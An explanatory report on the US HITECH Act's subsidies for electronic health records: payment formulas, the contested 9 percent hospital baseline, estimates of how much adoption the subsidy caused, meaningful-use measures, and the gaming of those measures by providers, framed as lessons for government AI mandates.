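# Subsidized adoption of electronic health records in the United States and its lessons for government AI mandates

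## What the HITECH Act set out to do and who took part

Under the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of February 2009, the United States federal government paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic health records (EHRs), software in which clinicians record, order and look up a patient's care. Payments began in 2011 and came to more than $30 billion, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (2026), a study of medication-safety software, and adoption became nearly universal. Many clinicians found the software slow and awkward, and federal prosecutors later accused several EHR vendors of cheating on the government's certification test and reached settlements with them. Governments that now set targets for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) face similar choices about what to count, whom to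 pay, which products to approve, and how to tell whether anyone is better off.

### Medical records before 2009

*Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (2008), a report by the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates costs for Congress, describes a patient's care in a paper office and then in an electronic one. On paper, the doctor writes or dictates notes, gives the patient a prescription, and checks it against the patient's allergies if the chart lists them. When the patient needs a specialist, the doctor should send part of the chart ahead in a letter. Often no letter arrives, so the patient fills out a medical history again and the specialist may repeat tests that the first doctor already ordered.

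With an EHR, the doctor picks parts of the diagnosis from a menu. The software checks each prescription for dosing errors, allergies and drug interactions, sends it to the pharmacy, and includes test results with referrals. Sending results to another doctor's system requires interoperability, the ability of different systems to exchange records and use what they receive. If a doctor's EHR cannot exchange records with the specialist's, the doctor gets little beyond the menus and prescription checks.

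By 2009 only 17 percent of American doctors and 10 percent of hospitals had even a basic electronic health record (EHR) system, according to the law professor Nicolas Terry's *Anticipating Stage Two* (2012). Ashish Jha of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues surveyed American hospitals in 2008, and about 63 percent of those they wrote to replied. The Harvard Gazette's *U.S. hospitals slow to adopt electronic health records, citing cost* (2009) reports that 1.5 percent of hospitals had a "comprehensive" EHR, with 24 functions running in every major clinical unit. Another 7.6 percent had a "basic" EHR, with ten functions in at least one unit.

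Among hospitals without an EHR, 73 percent cited a lack of capital as a barrier, 44 percent cited the cost of upkeep, and 36 percent cited resistance from physicians. Hospitals that already had an EHR were less likely to cite the financial barriers but still named physician resistance as a major barrier. A system could cost a hospital between $20 million and $200 million. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the initial cost for an office doctor at about $25,000 to $45,000. In one survey, many practices reported that productivity fell by 10 to 15 percent for at least several months while people learned the system.

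### Why buyers held back

The economic argument for subsidizing EHRs depended on who collects the savings. High cost alone does not justify a subsidy, since doctors buy plenty of expensive equipment without one. The Congressional Budget Office distinguished internal savings, which the buyer keeps, from external savings, which go to other providers, insurers or patients. If an EHR shows a doctor that a patient had a scan last week, and the doctor cancels the repeat, the insurer saves the price of a scan, but the doctor who paid for the EHR saves nothing. Under fee-for-service payment, where insurers pay for each service separately, a doctor who owns the scanner loses a fee. Economists call this a market failure, in which a purchase that would benefit society as a whole does not happen because the buyer would keep too little of the gain.

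Insurers could in principle pay doctors to buy the software, since insurers stand to gain. The budget analysts used two hypothetical competitors to explain why insurers are reluctant to do so. If Plan A pays extra to doctors who use EHRs, Plan B gets the same savings for free on the patients it covers at those practices. Plan A's members can also switch plans at the next annual enrollment, so Plan A may lose the long-run benefits of their better care. The federal government has no such competitor, and it already pays most doctors and hospitals through Medicare, its insurance program mainly for people over 65.

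The best evidence for this account comes from organizations that both pay for care and provide it. Kaiser Permanente, whose health plan and hospitals are jointly owned, and the Department of Veterans Affairs both adopted EHRs early. But they are also very large and have money and technical staff that a solo practice lacks, so their early adoption does not isolate the effect of incentives. The hospital survey also points to a shortage of money, since more than twice as many hospitals cited lack of capital as cited an unclear return on the investment.

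Adoption was already growing before the subsidy. A month before the law passed, the Congressional Budget Office (2009) forecast that 45 percent of hospitals and 65 percent of physicians would have a qualifying system by 2019 without a subsidy, compared with about 70 and 90 percent with one. On those figures, roughly two-thirds of the hospitals with a system in 2019 would have bought one regardless. The office expected near-universal adoption within 25 years either way, which suggests that the subsidy mostly sped up adoption. The Cato Institute, in *Should Government Subsidize and Regulate Electronic Health Records*, later questioned whether there had been a market failure to correct.

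### The three parts of the law and the parties

Under the HITECH Act, Medicare and Medicaid, the joint federal and state program for people on low incomes, would pay doctors and hospitals over several years to adopt electronic health records. Medicare would pay up to $44,000 per doctor, and would later cut its payments to those that did not adopt them.

To receive the money, a doctor or hospital had to show "meaningful use" by performing a list of measured tasks with the software. Pete Stark (2010), the congressman who wrote the Medicare part of the scheme, explained the reason for this condition in *Congressional Intent for the HITECH Act*. He had often heard from doctors who installed a system and then used it as a fancy scheduling program, or scanned old charts into it to free up the records room. Paying for installation alone would have rewarded them. Congress left the list to the Department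 of Health and Human Services and expected the department to make it harder over time.

The software also had to be certified. A certification criterion is a function that an EHR must demonstrate, such as keeping a list of the patient's medications. Stark hoped that common standards would also push vendors away from the conflicting formats that kept records from moving between offices. Congress also set aside $2 billion for support, including regional centers to help small practices choose and install a system.

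Two federal agencies ran the program. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) led the writing of the meaningful use rules and paid the incentives. The federal health IT office, ONC, which President George W. Bush had created in 2004, issued the standards and certification criteria. The National Institute of Standards and Technology developed the test procedures, and private certification bodies authorized by ONC applied them to vendors' products. A hospital or doctor bought a certified product, clinicians used it, and the hospital or doctor sent CMS an attestation, a signed statement that CMS accepted without prior proof before paying.

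Vendors responded quickly. Surescripts, a company that routes electronic prescriptions, had 96 vendors with active prescribers on its network in early 2009 and 229 three years later, according to *HITECH Spurs EHR Vendor Competition and Innovation, Resulting in Increased Adoption* (2014), which its staff wrote with staff of two federal agencies.

The people who used the software all day had often neither chosen nor approved it. Congress excluded hospital-employed doctors from the payments because, as Terry notes, it assumed that they would use their hospital's system. So the hospital's managers signed the contract and the hospital received the money, while its doctors and nurses used the software. The certification body had reviewed the product before any hospital installed it. Doctors in small practices did choose their software, but only from certified products, and patients had no say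 at any point.

Information about faults did not pass easily back along this chain. In *Testimony to HIT Policy Committee, Adoption/Certification Workgroup*, Edward Shortliffe (2010) told ONC's advisers that, according to published research, some vendors' contracts impeded or prevented customers from fully disclosing errors and bugs. A hospital bound by such a clause could not easily warn the next buyer about a dangerous defect.

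### Proxy measures and Goodhart's law

It is hard to observe whether each doctor in a whole country is giving better care, so the agencies relied on proxy measures, which are countable things that stand in for the result wanted. For example, one early meaningful use task was to record smoking status for more than half of patients aged 13 and over. A doctor who sees this entry may help the patient quit, but it counts toward the payment whether or not anyone brings up smoking again.

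Proxies become less reliable once money depends on them. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, and the usual version of Goodhart's law today is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, parents who want their child to enjoy reading might offer a dollar for every book finished. Before the offer, the number of finished books was a fair sign of interest. Afterwards, the child picks the thinnest books on the shelf, which isn't cheating, and finishes more of them without becoming more interested in reading.

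Stark's example of doctors with scheduling programs shows that adoption was a weak proxy even before the government paid for it. Meaningful use tied payment more closely to care. David Blumenthal, the national coordinator who headed ONC, and Marilyn Tavenner, a senior CMS official, claimed more for the law in *The "Meaningful Use" Regulation for Electronic Health Records* (2010), writing that it tied payments to advances in "health care processes and outcomes". But the tasks they summarize are measured by counting entries, orders, messages and reports, and none makes payment depend on a patient's health improving.

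### Hopes and warnings before the money flowed

In a weekly address in January 2009, President Barack Obama promised to computerize the country's medical records within five years and said this would save billions of dollars and "countless lives" (Justin Starren's slides in *Revisiting the 2009 AMIA Policy Summit*, 2020). Stark cited an estimate that preventable medical errors killed about 100,000 Americans a year and expected wider use of good software to make "a serious dent" in that number. Studies by the RAND Corporation and the Center for Information Technology Leadership each put the potential net savings at about $80 billion a year, or about 4 percent of national health spending.

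Nine months before the law passed, the Congressional Budget Office challenged RAND's savings estimate. It noted that RAND had estimated what could be saved if the rest of health care changed too, and had left out studies that found no benefit or a loss, results that RAND's researchers attributed to poor or unfinished implementation. The office concluded that software alone would generally not save much while doctors still earned more by providing more services. In 2009, it estimated that the draft law would reduce health costs by about 0.3 percent from 2011 to 2019.

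Some people who wanted the program to work warned about the software itself. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), the professional society for people who develop and study health software, devoted its September 2009 policy meeting to unintended consequences. The slides from the meeting, which Starren co-chaired, list data overload, poorer data quality, trouble with user interfaces, and alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many warnings that they start to dismiss them. The participants urged the government to avoid "technology for technology's sake" and to pay for rigorous studies of the systems it was subsidizing. They thought local oversight would probably not be enough to keep the systems safe, but they called a rush to regulate EHRs as medical devices premature.

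These were expert forecasts, but some evidence supported them. Shortliffe, then AMIA's president, cited a 2005 study by Ross Koppel and colleagues on how computerized ordering can contribute to medication errors. He also relayed a proposal by safety researchers Dean Sittig and David Classen for a national board to investigate EHR hazards, a system for reporting them, and periodic on-site inspections of EHRs.

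The officials in charge heard all this. Blumenthal gave a keynote address at the meeting (Medindia, *David Blumenthal and Aneesh Chopra Give Keynote Addresses at AMIAs Conference*). Earlier that year, he had written that adoption would probably take more than financial rewards and penalties (Health Imaging, *Blumenthal: Health IT adoption will need more than incentives*). Shortliffe testified five months before CMS issued the first meaningful use rule. The meeting's full report, *Anticipating and addressing the unintended consequences of health IT and policy* (Bloomrosen, Starren and colleagues, 2011), came out in January 2011, the year payments began.

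Stark's original bill scheduled the first payments for 2013. The incoming administration wanted the money paid out as soon as possible, partly because HITECH was in an economic stimulus package, and Congress moved the date to 2011. Stark recalled that some members thought this was overly optimistic. The change left less than two years for agencies to agree on standards and set up certification, vendors to rebuild their products, and hospitals to install them.

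### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2009 | Congress passes the HITECH Act as part of the stimulus package. |
| September 2009 | AMIA holds its meeting on unintended consequences. |
| July 2010 | CMS issues the final rule for Stage 1 of meaningful use. |
| 2011 | The first incentive payments go out. |
| 2014 | The earliest participants move to Stage 2, with more demanding tasks. |
| 2015 | Medicare begins cutting payments to non-users. Congress votes to fold doctors' meaningful use reporting into a broader Medicare quality program. By September more than 478,000 providers have received incentives, according to CMS figures that the Cato Institute cites. |
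| December 2016 | Congress passes the 21st Century Cures Act, which prohibits information blocking: practices that unreasonably hinder access to or exchange of health records. |
| 2018 | CMS renames the program "Promoting Interoperability". |
| January 2024 | ONC publishes a rule under which certified software must give users information about how its predictive tools work. |
| January 2026 | More than 95 percent of hospitals and almost 90 percent of clinics have an EHR, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. |

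## Setting the adoption target and the payment

A government that subsidizes a technology has to decide what counts as adopting it, how much to pay and when to stop paying. Congress had President Obama's five-year goal in view when it wrote payment schedules that gave less to most of those who waited. Officials then measured progress from a baseline of 9 percent of hospitals, a survey figure that left out much of what hospitals had already installed.

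### What a doctor could collect

Medicare paid each participating doctor a yearly subsidy equal to 75 percent of the doctor's Medicare charges, up to a cap. For doctors who started in 2011 or 2012, CMS (2010) listed caps of $18,000, $12,000, $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000 over five years, for a maximum of $44,000. The maximum fell to $39,000 for doctors who started in 2013 and $24,000 for those who started in 2014. Medicare accepted no new entrants after 2014.

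According to CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid EHR Incentive Program Basics* (2012), doctors in the Medicaid program could start as late as 2016 and still receive the full $63,750, paid as $21,250 in the first year and $8,500 in each of five later years. They could skip years, and in the first year they only had to adopt, install or upgrade a certified system. A doctor who qualified for both programs had to choose one.

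A family doctor with $20,000 of Medicare charges a year who starts in 2011 gets three quarters of that, or $15,000, in the first year, because it falls below the cap. The caps then limit her to $12,000, $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000 over the next four years, for a total of $41,000. She gets $2,000 less if she waits until 2013, $17,000 less if she waits until 2014, and nothing if she waits until 2015. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system would cost $25,000 to $45,000, so an early subsidy might cover her whole purchase, while the $24,000 she would get by starting in 2014 would not quite cover the cheapest system.

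Medicare also cut its payments to doctors who were not meaningful users, by 1 percent in 2015 and by up to 5 percent in later years. This doctor would lose $200 in 2015 and at most $1,000 a year after that, much less than the software cost. The penalty mattered only to doctors who billed Medicare a lot.

### What a hospital could collect

For hospitals, Medicare multiplied three numbers:

payment for the year = initial amount × Medicare share × transition factor

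The initial amount was $2 million plus $200 for each discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th. The Medicare share was roughly the fraction of the hospital's inpatient days that Medicare patients used, adjusted upward for hospitals that gave charity care. The transition factor was 1 in the first year, then 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

Suppose a hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year after an average stay of five days. The formula counts 8,851 of the discharges, so the initial amount is $3,770,200. Medicare patients use 20,000 of the 50,000 inpatient days, and charity care makes up 5 percent of the hospital's charges. To adjust for charity care, CMS multiplies the 50,000 days by 0.95 to get 47,500. The Medicare share is 20,000 divided by 47,500, or about 42 percent. The first payment is that share of the initial amount, about $1.59 million, and the four payments together come to about $3.97 million.

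A hospital could also collect from Medicaid, under a similar formula, if Medicaid patients made up at least 10 percent of its volume. If they accounted for 15 percent of this hospital's patient days, it would get about $1.5 million more, for a total of about $5.5 million. *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) calculates a similar average for hospitals that had no advanced system in 2008. It puts the cost of installing and running one at $10 million or more for an average-sized hospital, so the subsidy paid perhaps half.

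Here are the totals for this doctor and this hospital by starting year, assuming the same patients and charges every year:

| First year | Medicare, example doctor | Medicaid maximum, any doctor | Medicare, example hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $41,000 | $63,750 | $3.97 million |
| 2012 | $41,000 | $63,750 | $3.97 million |
| 2013 | $39,000 | $63,750 | $3.97 million |
| 2014 | $24,000 | $63,750 | $2.38 million |
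| 2015 | $0 | $63,750 | $1.19 million |
| 2016 | $0 | $63,750 | $0 |

ONC told doctors in its *EHR Incentive Payment Timeline*, "It pays to get started early!" In the first year, a doctor or hospital had to report on only 90 consecutive days, so one with a system in use by the end of June could still earn a full first payment.

Penalties gave hospitals a second reason to adopt quickly. Medicare raises its hospital rates each year to keep up with costs, and hospitals that were not meaningful users lost a quarter of that increase in 2015, half in 2016 and three quarters from 2017, according to CMS's *2019 Medicare Electronic Health Record (EHR) Incentive Program Payment Adjustment Fact Sheet* (2018). CMS based the cuts on reporting from two years earlier, so a hospital had to report successfully in 2013 to avoid the 2015 cut. Hospitals could apply for exceptions if, for example, they had no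 adequate internet access, a natural disaster had hit them, or their vendor had failed to get its product certified. By 2018 more than 96 percent of eligible hospitals were meaningful users.

The bonuses ended years ago, but the hospital penalty is still in force. In fiscal 2027, Medicare's payment rate will fall by 0.1 percent for a hospital that is not a meaningful user, instead of rising by 2.3 percent, according to the Healthcare Financial Management Association's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026). A hospital that bills Medicare $40 million a year for inpatient care would lose about $960,000, and a similar amount each further year that it was not a meaningful user.

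### The 9 percent baseline

Officials usually measured the program's success from the 2008 survey by Ashish Jha and colleagues, in which about 9 percent of hospitals had at least a "basic" EHR. They often dropped the word "basic". In 2013, for example, the White House announced that just 9 percent of hospitals "had adopted electronic health records" in 2008, which sounds as if the other 91 percent used paper records.

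A basic EHR had ten functions, including medication lists, lab reports, discharge summaries, physicians' notes and drug ordering, and a hospital with nine counted the same as a hospital with none. Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020), in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*, reanalyzed the same survey answers and found that half of the hospitals had at least seven of the ten. The most common number was eight, and only 8 percent had none.

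Everson and his colleagues worked out how high the 2008 figure could go under other reasonable definitions. The average hospital had 58 percent of the basic functions. On an industry scale of EHR progress, 42 percent of hospitals had reached at least the halfway stage. In a separate survey, 73 percent of hospitals had an EHR at least partly in place. They also estimated that 30 percent of hospitals may have had a basic EHR, after allowing for managers who ticked the wrong box. That estimate seems generous because it counts every hospital whose answers were statistically compatible with a full set of basic functions, including many that did lack drug ordering.

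The share of hospitals that have every required function can be low even when each function is common. If each of ten functions is present in 90 percent of hospitals, and the functions are missing independently of one another, only 35 percent of hospitals (0.9 to the tenth power) have all ten.

Jha's strict definition has some merit. Hospitals usually installed drug ordering and physicians' notes last, and an EHR can warn a doctor about an allergy at the moment of ordering only if the doctor orders in it. Jha's figure therefore shows that few hospitals had their doctors fully working in the software. But it is a poor starting point for a trend, especially when the end point uses another definition. Everson and colleagues cite a 2019 news graphic that showed adoption rising from 9 percent in 2008 to 72 percent in 2011. The 72 percent counts hospitals that had a certified EHR, and under Jha's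 definition it would have been 28 percent. Researchers have also mixed definitions. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* reports an 87-point rise among hospitals since 2008, using a series that switches to certified EHRs in 2014.

The baseline may also have affected who got the money. Hospitals seemed to be behind the 17 percent reported for doctors, but doctors needed only eight functions to qualify. Over the life of the program, 98 percent of eligible hospitals took part and received $21.8 billion, compared with 60 percent of eligible office-based providers, who received $16.2 billion. Everson and his colleagues suggest that a fairer count might have led to more generous payments for doctors, and to hospital payments aimed at those with the most functions still to install. They acknowledge that this is speculation. Jha's survey appeared in spring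 2009, after Congress had passed the law, so it could have influenced the agencies' rules more easily than the statute.

### How much adoption the subsidy bought

Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) made the best-known estimate of the subsidy's effect. The law paid short-term acute care hospitals, the ordinary kind that treat an illness or injury and send the patient home, but excluded several other kinds, so the researchers could compare the two groups. They had survey answers from 2008 to 2015 for 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results*.

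Before the payments, the share of eligible hospitals with at least a basic EHR rose by 3.2 percentage points a year. From 2011 it rose by 14.2 points a year, an increase of 11.0 points in the yearly gain. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly gain rose by 3.2 points, from 0.1 to 3.3. The difference between these increases is 7.8 points. Healthcare Innovation's *MU Program Led to Spike in Hospitals' EHR Adoption Rates* (2017) gives it as 7.9, calculated from unrounded figures. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as better software or a recovering economy.

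The subsidy added about 8 percentage points a year to adoption, which accounts for around 40 of the roughly 70 points that eligible hospitals gained between 2010 and 2015. If the comparison is sound, adoption would have risen the other 30 points without the subsidy, from 15 percent to about 45 percent.

The comparison is sound only if the eligible hospitals would have sped up by the same 3.2 points without the money, and there are reasons to doubt this. The excluded hospitals provide long-term acute care, rehabilitation and psychiatric care. *Hospitals Ineligible For Federal Meaningful-Use Incentives Have Dismally Low Rates Of Adoption* (Wolf, Harvell and Jha, 2012) reports that only 2 to 6 percent of them had an EHR in 2009, compared with 12 percent of eligible hospitals. More than 80 percent of the long-term and rehabilitation hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with about half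 of the eligible ones. Congress also left these hospitals out partly because of doubts that they were ready for EHRs, so they would probably have adopted slowly with or without a subsidy, and that inflates the estimate.

Under the strict definition, a hospital that had eight functions in 2010 and added two more counts as a full new adopter. The excluded hospitals may have got some benefit from the program, through better products or pressure from the hospitals that sent them patients, which would make the estimate too low.

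Adler-Milstein and Jha recognized that the groups differed and that they could not separate the effect of the payments from the effects of the law's other parts, such as certification and the regional support centers. According to Healthcare Innovation, they also suspected that the payments worked because many hospitals already planned to buy an EHR and made the purchase a higher priority.

Dranove and his colleagues avoided the odd comparison group by comparing eligible hospitals with one another. They looked only at hospitals that did not belong to a chain, and took advantage of a payment formula that gave some hospitals much more than others relative to their size. Hospitals with larger expected payments started to buy faster after 2008. There was no such shift before the law, which supports a causal reading. Between 2008 and 2011 the share of all the hospitals studied with a contract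 for drug ordering or physicians' notes rose from 48 to 77 percent. The researchers estimate that without the subsidy the share would have been 67 percent in 2011 and would not have reached 77 percent until 2013.

The average payment to an adopting hospital was $6.2 million, and the government paid 77 hospitals for every 10 that adopted because of the subsidy, so each extra adopter cost about $48 million. This calculation is harsh, because the payments also encouraged hospitals to use their software, and the government could hardly have refused early adopters without punishing them for buying first. The study stops in 2011, the first year of payments, and the 2013 date is an extrapolation. The study also counted a hospital as an adopter when it signed a contract, possibly years before its doctors used the system.

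The two estimates differ partly because Dranove's group counted hospitals that had contracted for one of two functions, while Adler-Milstein and Jha counted only those with ten in operation. The subsidy might well have had a small effect on signing contracts and a larger one on getting the systems into use.

The evidence for doctors is weaker. Stephen Mennemeyer and colleagues fitted a model in which some doctors adopt on their own and others copy their peers. Use was 7 points higher than the model predicted, but the gap disappeared in alternative versions, according to the security consultant Steve Spearman. The researchers concluded that the payments had a weak effect and that doctors mostly imitated one another or responded to mandates, Medical Xpress (2015) reports. The coming penalties were themselves a mandate, so the law may have caused some of what the researchers call imitation.

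Federal survey figures are consistent with this. The share of office doctors with any EHR rose from 29.2 percent in 2006 to 48.3 percent in 2009, or 6.4 points a year, and then to 82.8 percent in 2014, or 6.9 points a year. The subsidy did not visibly speed up adoption, but it may have kept up a pace that would otherwise have dropped, since adoption usually slows as the remaining holdouts get more reluctant.

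### Other ways to spend the money

Some economists wanted a slower schedule. Michael Christensen and Dahlia Remler argued in 2009 that waiting had considerable value, because a practice that picks the wrong system pays heavily to switch. Marlow (2017) built on this argument in *Should Government Subsidize Electronic Health Records?*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. When a purchase is hard to reverse and the product is changing quickly, waiting may be sensible, and a subsidy with a deadline pushes buyers to choose from what is currently available. Marlow concluded that the payments "locked in" immature technology.

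He has no unsubsidized market to compare, so he cannot show that better software would have come along. The hospitals excluded from the subsidy did wait, and nobody has found that they ended up with better systems. But the argument for a slower schedule doesn't depend on lock-in. If the subsidy mainly moved purchases forward by a few years, its main benefit was those extra years of use, which are worth less when the product is poor. Congress could write a slower schedule, since Medicaid's let doctors wait until 2016 to start without losing any payments. But a slow schedule would have defeated the purpose of a stimulus package.

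Marlow preferred no subsidy at all. He wanted the government to decide which data every EHR must collect, require vendors and providers to share it at little or no cost, and leave the rest to the market. He cites a Tennessee doctor whose clinic could not send records electronically to the hospital across the street, so the doctor printed his notes for the hospital to re-enter. Shared standards would have helped that doctor more than a bonus did, but they would not have helped a hospital that lacked the capital to buy an EHR. Congress funded some shared support, but the $720 million for regional centers was small next to the $38 billion in incentive payments.

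The government could also have paid for better care and let doctors decide whether software would help them provide it. A randomized trial that Marlow describes suggests how that might have gone. Between 2009 and 2011, researchers gave 71 medical practices with new EHRs quality reports and bonuses for four measures of heart care, and gave 72 others only the reports. The bonus group did better on the four paid measures and worse on four unpaid ones, so paying for results also runs into Goodhart's problem. There was a practical obstacle in 2011 too, because a practice on paper charts couldn't easily report how many of its patients had their blood pressure under control.

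Dranove and his colleagues thought that the government could have reached meaningful use much more cheaply by relying on the penalties already in the law. This is plausible for hospitals, because a penalty of nearly a million dollars a year is a strong incentive and costs the Treasury nothing. A $200 penalty would not have swayed the family doctor with $20,000 of Medicare charges. Penalties would also have fallen hardest on the hospitals that could not afford a system. Wolf and his colleagues proposed low-interest loans for the excluded hospitals, and loans would have suited poorer eligible hospitals too, since most hospitals without an EHR had named capital as the obstacle.

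## Defining and verifying meaningful use

Under the HITECH Act, a doctor had to meet three conditions to count as a meaningful user: use a certified EHR "in a meaningful manner", connect it to exchange records, and report data on the quality of care to the government. Congress gave one example of the first condition, electronic prescribing. CMS and ONC had to turn the rest into requirements a doctor could report on a web form.

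### From goals to percentages

*Certification and Meaningful Use* (Terry, 2011) describes the grid the agencies worked from. They started with five broad goals, listed objectives under each, and gave each objective measures that a doctor could count. They spread the measures over three stages. For example, one goal was to engage patients and families in their care, and one of its objectives was to give patients prompt electronic access to their records. In Stage 1, a doctor met that objective by giving at least 10 percent of patients access within four business days.

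CMS first proposed a harder list of requirements. After the industry and members of Congress objected, it relaxed some measures and split the list into a mandatory core and a menu from which participants could choose, according to Terry. CMS hoped that an easier start would attract participants and that it could raise the requirements later.

In Stage 1, which began in 2011, CMS mainly wanted doctors to enter information in coded fields that software can sort and count. Doctors reported 15 mandatory measures and five from a menu of ten, while hospitals reported 14 and five. In Stage 2, which began in 2014, CMS raised many thresholds, made most of the old menu mandatory and put more weight on exchanging records. Doctors had 17 mandatory measures and three from a menu of six. These counts come from *Electronic Health Record Programs* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office,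 which audits federal programs for Congress. Participants normally spent two years at each stage, so a doctor who started in 2013 moved to Stage 2 in 2015.

CMS had planned a Stage 3 with stricter measures that could lead to better health. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* (2015) set eight objectives for Stage 3, optional in 2017 and required from 2018. Until then, CMS removed measures that were redundant or "topped out", meaning that nearly everyone already met them. It dropped recording smoking status, vital signs and demographics from the doctors' list of objectives. The American Hospital Association (2015) still called Stage 3 "too much too soon", because more than 60 percent of hospitals and about 90 percent of physicians had yet to attest to Stage 2.

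### One measure worked through

Most measures were percentages with a threshold. The Stage 1 measure on ordering medications by computer required a doctor to enter at least one medication order in the EHR for more than 30 percent of the patients the doctor saw in the reporting period who had at least one medication on their list. Each patient counted once.

Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 different patients in 90 days, and 800 of them take at least one medication. She enters at least one order by computer for 280 of those 800 and writes all her other orders by hand. Her score is 280 divided by 800, or 35 percent, so she passes. She would have failed with 240 patients, because that is exactly 30 percent and the score must be above 30 percent.

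For Stage 2, CMS counted orders instead of patients and raised the threshold to more than 60 percent. If the same 800 patients need 2,000 medication orders and she enters 700 of them by computer, she again scores 35 percent but now fails, because she needs at least 1,201. She must also enter more than 30 percent of her laboratory orders and more than 30 percent of her radiology orders by computer.

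Counting prescriptions instead of patients mattered as much as the new threshold. In Stage 1, a patient with eight prescriptions counted in full if the doctor entered one of them in the EHR, although the EHR could not check the other seven for interactions as she wrote them.

Other measures required only a yes or no answer, such as whether a doctor had kept drug interaction checks switched on for the whole period or had produced one report listing patients with a particular condition. Doctors could also claim exemptions when a measure did not fit their practice or they had too few cases. In 2011 and 2012, CMS allowed exemptions from 14 of the doctors' measures and seven of the hospitals'. Almost a fifth of the doctors in the Medicare program claimed an exemption from the measure on computerized medication ordering.

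There was no partial credit. A doctor who met 19 of her 20 Stage 1 measures received nothing for that year.

### What the counts showed

Medicare participants cleared most Stage 1 thresholds easily. The table uses GAO's figures for "eligible professionals", who were mostly doctors but also included dentists and members of a few other professions. The last two columns cover 2012, when everyone was still in Stage 1.

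| Task | Stage 1: more than | Stage 2: more than | Reported the measure | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order medications by computer | 30% of patients on medication | 60% of medication orders | 82% | 83% |
| Send prescriptions electronically | 40% | 50% | 79% | 83% |
| Record smoking status | 50% | 80% | nearly 100% | 92% |
| Record vital signs | 50% | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Store lab results as coded data | 40% (menu) | 55% | 60% | 93% |
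| Check medication lists when a patient arrives from elsewhere | 50% (menu) | 50% | 44% | 90% |
| Send a summary of care with a referral or transfer | 50% (menu) | 50%, and 10% electronically | 13% | 91% |

These scores are self-reported and come only from participants who passed. An average also cannot show how many doctors did only the minimum, though an average of 83 percent against a threshold of 30 leaves little room for a large cluster just above the threshold. Most doctors probably went well past it because a practice that starts ordering by computer has little reason to keep using paper prescriptions for most of its patients. If so, the program's effect came mostly from getting doctors to start using a function, and the exact percentage required hardly mattered.

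The menu had more influence on what participants did. Every hospital reported the measure that required a single list of patients with one condition, but only 8 percent reported sending summaries of care. Hospitals that chose the summaries measure averaged 83 percent on it, so it was feasible for those set up for it. Many others may have had nobody ready to receive the documents. Either way, the menu let most participants put off exchanging records, although the law made exchange one of its three conditions. The only mandatory Stage 1 measure directly about exchange between providers was a single test of whether the software could do it, and CMS dropped that test in 2013.

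A high score could also be based on very few requests. In Stage 1, participants had to give an electronic copy of the record to more than half of the patients who asked for one. Hospitals that reported this measure averaged 96 percent in 2012, but they often had fewer than four requests a year. About two-thirds of hospitals claimed an exemption from the measure.

### The rule on patients viewing their records

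For Stage 2, CMS required hospitals and doctors to put patients' records online instead of providing copies on request. Hospitals had to post a patient's information within 36 hours of discharge, and doctors within four days of having it, for more than half of their patients. They also needed more than 5 percent of their patients to view, download or transmit their records.

GAO reported that the American Hospital Association, the American Medical Association and a group representing hospital technology chiefs told the government this would be difficult. Their objection was reasonable because a doctor can offer a login but can't make a patient use it, and hospitals had just seen how rarely patients asked for electronic copies. There was no partial credit, so a doctor could lose the whole year's payment if too few of her patients used their logins.

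In October 2015 CMS cut the threshold from more than 5 percent of patients to a single patient for 2015 and 2016, with 5 percent to return in 2017, according to a CMS fact sheet. The American Hospital Association described the change as a response to the concerns of hospitals and physicians. Physicians Practice's *New Meaningful Use Rules* reports that CMS also dropped a requirement that 5 percent of a doctor's patients send a secure message, and instead let doctors show that they had the capability. The American College of Physicians complained that the relief came too late for many of its members. Fewer than 90 days of 2015 remained when CMS released the rule, so a doctor who was not already collecting the data could not fit in a 90-day reporting period.

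Under the looser rule, a doctor could pass by helping one patient log in during a visit. GAO's *Health Information Technology* (2017) examined the 2015 data, and Fierce Healthcare's *Despite federal push to offer EHR access, patient engagement is low* reports that, on average, 15 percent of hospital patients and nearly a third of patients at physician practices logged in. Both averages are well above the original 5 percent threshold, so the typical participant could have met it. Practices with older patients or poor internet service may still have been unable to, and some of those may have already left the program.

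GAO reasonably described patient use as relatively low. The patients it interviewed found access useful but could not combine records from different providers. Because a practice needed only one patient to access their records to meet the threshold, it had no financial reason to find out why others did not.

### Dead letter boxes

To get doctors and hospitals to share records, CMS required them to adopt secure e-mail and count the messages they sent. *The HITECH Era in Retrospect* (Halamka and Tripathi, 2017) reports that many organizations set up "dead letter boxes", addresses that existed to receive the required messages whether or not anyone used them for patient care. John Halamka was a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and Micky Tripathi, who later headed ONC, ran a Massachusetts nonprofit that promoted EHRs.

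A hospital that referred or transferred 1,000 patients in a Stage 2 reporting period had to send at least 101 care summaries electronically. To send them to the doctors and nursing homes that would treat the patients next, the hospital needed their secure addresses, and there was no national directory. Many of the places that took patients after a hospital stay had also received no subsidy and had no EHR. Sending the summaries to a mailbox that nobody checked took little effort, met the requirement, and earned the hospital the same score as sending them to doctors who read them.

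Halamka and Tripathi don't say how many organizations did this, and "many" is their impression. But they had 50 years of combined experience in health technology and were criticizing a program they had supported.

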